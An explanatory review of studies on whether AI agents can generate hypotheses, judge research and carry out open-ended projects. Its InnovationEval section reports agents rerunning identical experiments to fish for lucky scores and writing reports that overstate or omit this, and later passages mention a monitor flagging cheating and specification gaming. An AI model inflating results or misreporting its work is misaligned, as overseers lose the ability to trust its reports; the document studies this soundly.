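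Another objection is that training pushes models towards consensus. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually adjust it to give answers that human raters prefer, which tends to make its answers more alike. To test whether this affects hypotheses, Bisht and colleagues asked each of 12 models from four companies for ten new hypotheses based on each of 102 papers in materials science and biology. They converted the hypotheses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction.

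| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers from the same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between answers from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The last two rows show estimates of how many distinct ideas the ten answers contain. The estimate would be 1 if all ten were the same and 10 if they had nothing in common. Using ten models instead of one raised the estimate by less than 1, so mixing models, as Station does, may add less variety than expected.

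The experiment doesn't show that training on human preferences caused the similarity, because it didn't compare models before and after this training. It also lacks a human comparison, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might suggest similar next steps too. Bisht and colleagues worry that models are poor at connecting distant concepts, and they say Dunbar found that making such connections is the main reason scientists revise hypotheses. But nearly all the analogies Dunbar recorded stayed within biology, so this weakness may matter less than they suggest.

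Their strongest evidence is a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their conclusions after a contradictory result in only 26% of cases. An agent that does this can't follow Platt's method, however good its hypotheses are. The choice of language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success, and the surrounding software for only 1.5%. Results from Station and Sage-Taiyi suggest that the software can matter much more, at least for rediscovering findings or proposing ideas. The results may differ because the tasks and software were different, so the 1.5% probably doesn't apply to every design.

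### Proposed remedies

Bisht and colleagues suggest a public registry in which AI systems would have to record each hypothesis before testing it. A program could record them automatically, and the registry would preserve the failures that journals leave out. Future models could learn from these records, and developers could reward a model for proposing ideas that aren't already in the registry. EvoScientist keeps a similar record on a small scale, storing research directions that failed as well as ones that looked feasible, and looks up the most relevant ones when it starts on a new goal. But this record belongs to one system, so it doesn't include other laboratories' failures unless someone adds them.

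They recommend using videos of laboratory work, with comments from experienced researchers, to teach models tacit knowledge. Public reviews of papers and funding proposals could give models examples of scientific judgement. Reviews of proposals would be especially useful because reviewers write them before knowing how the experiments turn out. To protect variety, developers could train models to reproduce the full range of experts' opinions instead of the most popular answer. Using groups of agents with different personas costs less than this training, but ASCollab's test didn't show whether the personas work.

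Bisht and colleagues would also train models on simulations of molecules and machines, which can produce huge numbers of failures quickly. Researchers have already improved a model's answers to International Physics Olympiad problems by training it on simulated physics. But a simulation contains only the effects its programmers included. When Google DeepMind published GNoME's predictions of 2.2 million crystal structures, other researchers had already independently made 736 of them. Probably no one had tried to make most of the rest, but two chemists who evaluated the predictions found that the overwhelming majority were not new, not practical to make or not useful.

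Finally, an AI scientist needs a record of its beliefs that it can revise as results come in. Bisht and colleagues suggest a network of hypotheses and observations with a probability attached to each. A surprising measurement would then change the probability of every hypothesis that depends on it, and the system could choose the experiment likely to be most informative. They consider Kosmos's world model only a partial solution, because sharing information doesn't make agents revise their beliefs. Sage-Taiyi comes closer, since it records how well the evidence supports each judgement and which ideas share an assumption. Adam was already revising probabilities in the 2000s, but its hypotheses were precise statements in logic, which are much easier to assign probabilities to than the loosely worded hypotheses that language models write.

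## Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

People still choose the question or theme for most AI research systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets (cited in Kanke, 2026, *rTaste*). If the best researchers stand out mainly for their research taste, AI can't copy them until it can make these decisions well.

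Taste also matters more as agents improve at the rest of the research loop, because they can propose far more experiments than laboratories can run. Suppose agents propose 1,000 experiments, of which 50 are worth running, and a laboratory can run only 50. A random selection would include two or three of the good ones. Now suppose a judge scores every proposal, and scores a good proposal above a poor one 60% of the time. If its scores for good and poor proposals follow bell curves of the same width, its top 50 will include about five good ones. A judge that is right 77% of the time would find about 12. Even weak taste is useful, but a thousand copies of a weak judge are no better than one if they all make the same mistakes.

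Research taste is hard to train because the feedback is poor. A verifier can often check a model's coding answer within seconds, but it can take years to see whether a research direction was good, and even then the result is noisy. Luck explains most of the difference in citations between papers, so a model that learned from the success of individual papers would mostly be learning from luck. A mediocre paper on a popular topic can also get more attention than a good one on a neglected topic, and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have achieved. People get round some of these problems by working for years with someone who already has good judgement.

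### What the training rewards

Researchers mostly measure taste by citations, the results of past experiments or the preferences of experts, any of which can reward the wrong thing.

*TastyBench* scores a model's research taste by how well its ranking of papers correlates with a ranking based on citations. Its creators collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. The model ranks the same papers by comparing their methods in pairs. A recent model may score well because its training data shows which papers became famous. Papers on crowded topics or by well-known authors also attract more citations, and the minimum of 20 excludes the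 failures that good taste is supposed to avoid.

Experimental results are closer to what we want to know. Kanke cites studies in which models predict which of two published ideas will do better on a benchmark, and another in which researchers ran every candidate experiment to train a model that scores hypotheses. But whether an experiment succeeds depends on the threshold someone sets. In Kanke's own study, agents proposed four versions of an experiment to test whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea that they do, but the three versions that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, while the one that required 8 failed. A model rewarded for passing would learn to set low thresholds or propose experiments with easily predictable results.

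Expert preferences can be collected much sooner than results. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses about their own work. A model extracted the central puzzle and its background from each paper, and the team removed passages that gave away the scientists' hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

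Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as strongly on how probable it seemed as on how novel it was. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. A model trained to suggest what scientists want to pursue would therefore learn to suggest safe, familiar ideas.

To see whether a model could learn the scientists' preferences, Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small one on pairs of hypotheses that the same person had rated. The model gives each hypothesis a score s, and

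chance that a scientist prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that the scientist prefers A is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the scientists' preferences, and requires a larger lead where the ratings were further apart. The trained model beat leading AI judges by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists more often than reviewers agree with one another. So a model can learn much of what experts like, but will also learn any mistakes they share.

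Without this training, models were poor judges. The team gave three models from 2025 the same instructions as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good, whereas the scientists were harsh on weak ideas. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty rating of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support such a gap.

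The models were just as unlikely to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist. Such a hypothesis was central to only 0.8% of papers, but for 90.6% of those papers, none of the models suggested one. Bao and colleagues think one reason may be that journals publish few negative findings, so few appear in the models' training data.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 leading models could judge the soundness of the methods in 1,099 real research proposals before anyone had spent time or computing power on the work. According to Kanke, they found that the models were strongly biased towards approval. An agent that approves nearly every idea gains little from checking its ideas first.

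### When someone else has chosen the problem

Taste includes picking a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tests the last two on eight open-ended tasks typical of research at AI companies. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent that is the same for every model carries them out. This keeps a good programmer from passing as a good experimenter. The benchmark measures taste by how much computing the experiments need:

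compute multiplier = computing an expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing the model needs to reach it

If an expert uses 40 hours on a powerful AI chip to reach a score, Claude Opus 5.5 would reach it in about 17, a multiplier of 2.3. This compares the model, the best of 20, with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but it is unclear by how much.

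The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but performance measured by final scores kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge if scores rise slowly late in a run, because a slightly better score then saves a lot of computing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar comparison on real work. Anthropic searched sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher pursued an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best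 model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do, and Anthropic itself says the comparison isn't like-for-like. When it repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model with these success rates would win about 24% of all comparisons. The judge and the models being tested were also all versions of Claude, which may share preferences. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at noticing a poor direction.

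Anthropic also questions how much the choice of problem matters in AI research. It argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that researchers make most of their progress in between by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the kind of taste Sherburn measured may be enough for much of AI research. It would help less in fields where researchers don't yet know which questions to ask.

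### Choosing between proposals

Many research decisions can't be settled by a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research, which often aims to prevent problems in systems that don't exist yet. They started with 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, for a total of 45, and the model wrote three new proposals for each.

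Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people assessed each proposal, first separately and then after discussing it with a partner. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that people had discussed and were strongly confident in. The team analysed recordings of the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In another 17%, one person had misread the proposal.

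For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But it suggests that a model can be very good at carrying out tasks without being good at judging proposals.

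Each proposal answered a question. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well it did so, but the models often judged by this anyway, which explains some of their errors. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Changing the order of the proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

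Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison in *TASTE* was unfair, because the human judges had discussed their answers with each other and the models had not. One of *TASTE*'s creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The human standard isn't very high either, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

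A bigger problem is that a test like TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Expert reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop the project that later won him a Nobel Prize, and a model that backed him would have lost a point on such a test. Nobody has carried out the projects in TASTE's 92 pairs to find out which were better. The test also includes only pairs with a confident answer, which leaves out the close calls, on which the researchers disagreed about half the time.

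TASTE and TasteVal give such different results partly because they measure different things. In TasteVal, an experiment either raises the score or doesn't. A TASTE creator who replied on LessWrong expects developers to train this sort of taste by default because it is easy to measure, but is unsure how far it will carry over to research without a score. The creator also suspects that practice on one kind of hard-to-verify research doesn't transfer easily to others, since otherwise models would already be much better.

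### Coming up with something worth doing

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on six models a large library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and asked them to propose research. The researchers then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that research communities in the same four areas of computer science published between January and August 2026.

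The first comparison concerns what the proposals cite. For a proposal and a human paper,

similarity = references in both ÷ references in either

If a proposal and a paper each have 30 references and share 10, their similarity is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The team matched every proposal with the most similar human paper, and every human paper with the most similar proposal, then combined the two averages. It compared the human papers with one another in the same way to get a human level, which was between 16% and 21% depending on the area. Agents reached about 26% of that level.

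The second comparison was of ideas, with a language model summarising each paper or proposal under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and judging which headings matched. Rarer matches count for more, so a heading on which half of the human papers match another gets a weight of 1, and one on which only a thirty-second do gets a weight of 5. Agents reached only 18% of the human level. For work on machine-learning systems, human papers scored 13.56% against one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that could read one another's proposals scored 2.30%, and agents using the older Llama 4 Scout scored 5.95% in the same arrangement. Making the group of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap.

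The agents found the same problems as people much more often than the same ways of solving them. This resembles Hamming's distinction between an important problem and one that somebody has a way to attack.

IdeaTaste probably makes the gap look larger than it is. People writing in mid-2026 knew about that year's models and results and could read one another's preprints, while the agents had nothing from after 2025. Researchers also follow fashions, so a proposal that nobody else pursued could be an overlooked opportunity. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without telling them which were which. Proposals unlike any human paper got the worst reviews, especially for their expected chance of success, which suggests that most were just weaker. But the reviewers may have preferred familiar ideas, as the scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues did.

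In rTaste, Kanke tested AI agents' research ideas by having them carried out. Six models each read seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, which were too new to have much follow-up work. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments, defined what would count as success for each, estimated the probability of success and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. It did this once as a single agent and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a leader. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three models audited the results.

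The auditors judged 194 of the experiments, or 47%, to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper with an idea that few researchers would think of. Many of the proposed experiments were fairly predictable. When Kanke asked the models to list obvious follow-ups to each paper, 44% of the proposed experiments appeared on the lists. For one paper, all four larger models proposed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

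| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 (alone) | The same (team) | Beyond the paper and not obvious, out of about 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 3.29 | 42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 3.71 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 2.00 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 12 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were much more adventurous than the two Claude models, but the AI reviewers more often recommended following up the Claude models' experiments with a larger study. So the model with the best taste depends on whether one wants originality or a promising lead. Teams cost about 56% more than single agents, but Kanke found no clear overall improvement in the quality of their proposals.

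The agents were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. The agents' forecasts beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions forecast about as well, so the agents' reading and literature searches hadn't measurably improved their forecasts.

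With only seven papers, Kanke could easily have missed a modest advantage. The auditors were also AI models, and two of the three were among the six contestants, so even the verdict that an experiment was valuable is a model's opinion. rTaste improves on IdeaTaste because that opinion is about a finished experiment rather than a plan.

### Copying one person's taste

Experts disagree so much that an average of their preferences may not describe anyone's taste. AI could instead copy one outstanding researcher, which is also closer to the original proposal.

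*MirrorMind* (2025) describes how to build a copy of a scientist from their papers, along with any notes or transcripts. The system stores searchable passages, summaries of how the scientist's interests changed over time, and a network of the concepts and methods they favour, with a description of how they reason. When someone asks a question, the system loads the network and description, finds the most relevant period of the scientist's career, retrieves passages from it and gives all of this to a language model, without retraining the model. The copy can therefore draw only on what the scientist wrote down, which often leaves out how they reached a discovery.

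One could test such a copy by having it pick the scientist's next paper out of ten, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. A high score would show that the copy can predict the scientist's choices, but it might be easy to get. Someone who has studied one protein for ten years will probably write about it again, so a program could pick that paper by its subject alone. A high score also wouldn't show that the choices were good. A perfect copy would repeat the scientist's bad decisions along with the good ones, and it would have little evidence to use in a new field, where good taste would be most useful.

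Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tested whether one researcher's taste improves the research AI agents do. Their agents looked for better ways to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a cluttered room. An earlier version of the agents had kept making small adjustments to the best design so far. In the new version, agents had to record a prediction before each experiment, along with a result that would disprove it, and could not change the prediction afterwards. The team also built kkanbu, a program that stores one researcher's values, opinions and patterns of reasoning as a network. Agents could ask it what to search for, what to try next and which results to examine, and it answered in the researcher's voice.

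The team ran the whole system across eleven lines of research with kkanbu and again without it. In both runs, about three-quarters of the agents' hypotheses were wrong, and neither run fell back into small adjustments. The fixed predictions, or some other part of the new structure, seem to have prevented that relapse without stored taste. The best newly trained controller came from the run without kkanbu.

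Kkanbu changed what the agents explored. Only the agents in the run with kkanbu tried adjusting a finished controller while the robot was moving, which gave the best result that either run achieved without retraining. They also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the agents in the other run kept rediscovering them. But a shared notebook that didn't reflect anyone's research taste might have done the same.

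This is a better test than asking whether a copy sounds like its original, because the robot either reaches its goal or hits something. But it covers only one researcher and one run of each version, so chance could explain which run found the better controller. The result could also mean that kkanbu copied the researcher's interests accurately, but that those interests were no better on this problem than the language model's own.

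## Can AI agents carry an open-ended project through to a discovery?

An agent that judges proposals well might still test a promising idea badly, misread the result or give up too early. To find out whether agents can handle the whole research process, several groups have given them a project, a large computing budget and days to work on it.

### Reinventing a published method

The research group Epoch AI uses a test called InnovationEval to measure whether AI agents can invent a machine-learning method as good as a recent human one they have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The published method the agents had to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which improves a language model after its initial training on text.

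Developers often improve a model by having it attempt problems many times while a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. Training makes successful attempts more likely, but a single mark doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. SDPO uses more detailed feedback, such as error messages. If the model writes a program that crashes, SDPO gives the same model the error message and recalculates the probability it assigns to each word of the program. The faulty line usually becomes much less likely. SDPO then trains the model towards these revised probabilities for when it doesn't have the error message.

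Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, but no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, and nobody helped them think of ideas, write code, interpret results or decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that fell outside the task, only 15% remained, and Sol seems to have got that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

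The agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. For example, if a method's true score is 50 and luck typically moves a run's score by 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 53. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both agents also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that the mechanisms did little or came from earlier work.

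While Epoch was finishing the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but never cited a source for the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out.

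InnovationEval sets a high standard because SDPO worked well enough to publish, unlike many human attempts to invent a training method. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean Sol did 15% as well as a typical researcher would. The score also covers only one method, and an agent might do better or worse with another.

### Answering an unpublished paper's question

InnovationEval still gave the agents a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers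 have spent months on the same problem, while an ordinary conference reviewer may know little about it.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional money for GPUs, and full web access.

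The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised most of the twelve collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in an endless series of errors. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

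The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong in later decisions.

The agent studying tables considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly with small tests on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it began a paper arguing that no such signal existed inside the model, rather than designing a better test or looking for a seventh approach. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent studying personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours and try three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours because the first method gave some positive results. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the agent's main claim.

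Both agents were also warned repeatedly about flaws in their work. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never accepted one in about fifteen rounds. It raised many complaints that the human authors later made too, such as that the agent had picked its examples by hand. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer. In the laboratories Dunbar recorded, by contrast, most results that contradicted a hypothesis led the scientists to a new one.

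The agents didn't run out of resources either, since both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, Sol made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test its best candidate properly. Sol did find a real dataset to work with, but made no new contribution either.

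Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and a lead agent caught five cases in which its helpers had misreported something. The agents behaved better than those in InnovationEval, perhaps because they had no score to inflate.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate over self-improving AI could have influenced the study. Next time, they want the core team to include people who disagree with them. But the papers had faults that don't depend on anyone's view of AI. For instance, both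 exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

### Contests with a score

Agents have done much better when they could measure the result of each small change. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In one version, they try to reach a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as they can. In each step, the program reads some text and slightly adjusts the model. Contestants can change the optimizer, which is the rule for making these adjustments, and some related settings.

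For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), the AI company ran 18 models on this task in 153 separate runs, without internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Their score was

share of the human improvement = (3,290 − agent's steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, or 82% of the improvement humans had made. Claude Opus 5 reached 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and the older GPT-5.5 only 8%. A method counted as a record only if its average over eight training runs passed by a margin that luck alone would produce about one time in a thousand.

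Nearly all the models found similar ideas but differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or after their own bug made it fail. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together.

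The ranking is less certain than it looks. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. Fable 5's best run lasted nearly nine days and Opus 5's about three. After 24 hours, those two runs were only 35 steps apart, while two runs of the same model typically differed by 54. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied a similar approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried each for about half an hour on one GPU, and shared the results. Three to five benchmarks measured the behaviour,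 and for each of these

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. Because this mean multiplies the shares together, an agent that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall, so it couldn't succeed by fixing only what another benchmark tested. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

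The agents reduced all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

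The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, but a researcher might have fixed that after seeing the first result. The comparison is better evidence that agents can search cheaply than that they have better ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid each researcher $150.

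The starting point of the search also made little difference. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. With a quick and reliable score, an agent can recover from a poor first choice, so research taste matters less. People had already made some of the important choices, though, including which behaviours to study and how to measure them. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvements didn't carry over to others.

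A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, as the agents in InnovationEval did.

### The apple-picking model

If an agent can do a week's worth of a researcher's work, it seems that 52 runs should do a year's worth. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why they might not. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only a share λ. The share of apples left on the tree is then

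λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

Here H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are how quickly each finds apples within reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 40 of them. For every $1,000 spent, people find a tenth of all the remaining improvements, while agents find half of the remaining ones within their reach.

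| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| $2,000 | 19 | 30 |
| $4,000 | 34 | 38 |
| $5,000 | 41 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 65 | 40 |

With $4,000 or less, the agents look better than people, and at $5,000 they are about equal. With another $5,000, people find 24 more improvements and agents find only one more, so someone who tested both only at $5,000 might wrongly conclude that an agent can replace a researcher.

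The cheapest plan is to use agents first and then people. After $2,000 is spent on agents, 10 low apples and 60 high ones remain. The next $1,000 would yield five improvements if spent on agents and seven if spent on people, so the money should now go to people. A new model that could reach 60 apples instead of 40 would make agents worth using again for a while. Progress would jump with each new model rather than speed up permanently.

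In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated, on a loose reading of the evidence, that agents could do work that would take a professional between a week and a month. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut training time by about 11%, but most were small adjustments to settings. In the version of the nanoGPT contest that measures time, Muon, an optimizer invented by people, cut training time by 21%, while two changes credited to AI systems saved about 1% each. Cunningham (2026) adds in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all.

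The step-counting contest gives some support to the model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that agents had made about 10,000 training runs and got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. By August the human record was 2,600, which even the newer agents didn't match. Fable 5 also slowed down as the model predicts, saving 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next seven or eight. But people slow down too, so this doesn't show that Fable 5 was approaching a limit.

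One could test the apple-picking model by taking an agent whose progress has levelled off and running the same AI model again from that point, with the same tools. The apple-picking model would be wrong if the new runs kept finding improvements as easily as people working from the same point, or regularly produced deep ones like Muon. A single surprise wouldn't be enough, because nobody can say precisely in advance which apples are high. But if people call an improvement low just because an agent found it, no result could count against the apple-picking model.

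There is already some evidence that what an agent can discover isn't fixed. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable broke the record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly by using progressive resizing, which starts training on smaller images. In another set of runs, two models considered the same technique but never tried it, and got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. Repeated runs can therefore find something that earlier ones missed. It is also hard to call the Navier–Stokes proof, which took about 10,000 agents, an easy discovery, although that was mathematics and the agents shared their work.

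The model also treats the tree as fixed, a simplification that Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge. A human discovery can put new apples within agents' reach. For example, once somebody has invented an optimizer, agents can tune its settings. So agents may be most useful where people keep supplying new ideas.

### Why the results differ

The four sets of experiments differ in what judged the work, how long it lasted and whether the agents had to change course.

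| Study | Judge | Limit or length | What the agents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | A score | Best run nearly nine days | Add up small improvements | 82% of the human improvement |
| Chen and colleagues | Several scores | 48 hours | Search among training methods | Beat human ideas that nobody had tested |
| Owen and Bye | A score | 3,000 GPU-hours | Invent a method with a large effect | At best, 15% of the human improvement |
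| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors | Six days | Decide what counts as a good answer, and start again when ideas fail | Both papers rejected |

Long projects seem to be difficult when an early mistake can go uncorrected for days. In the optimizer contest, by contrast, a bad change showed up in the next measurement. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because the most successful run in the table was also one of the longest, while the agents in the shadow evaluations stopped early.

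Having a verifier helps, but it isn't enough. Both tasks had a score, yet Fable 5 achieved 82% of the human improvement in the optimizer contest and failed to improve performance in InnovationEval. This is probably because the contest rewarded many small changes that an agent could test and keep one at a time. SDPO's advantage came from a different way of learning from mistakes, and an agent adjusting the existing method would have had little sign that it was getting closer.

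The shadow evaluations required the agents to notice that their approach was failing and find a better one. The agent studying tables switched to an easier question, but it still couldn't answer that question with its evidence. Human researchers are also tempted to switch to easier questions, which is one reason they have supervisors. Station's supervisor and forced reflections target this weakness, and a shadow evaluation would be a good test of them.

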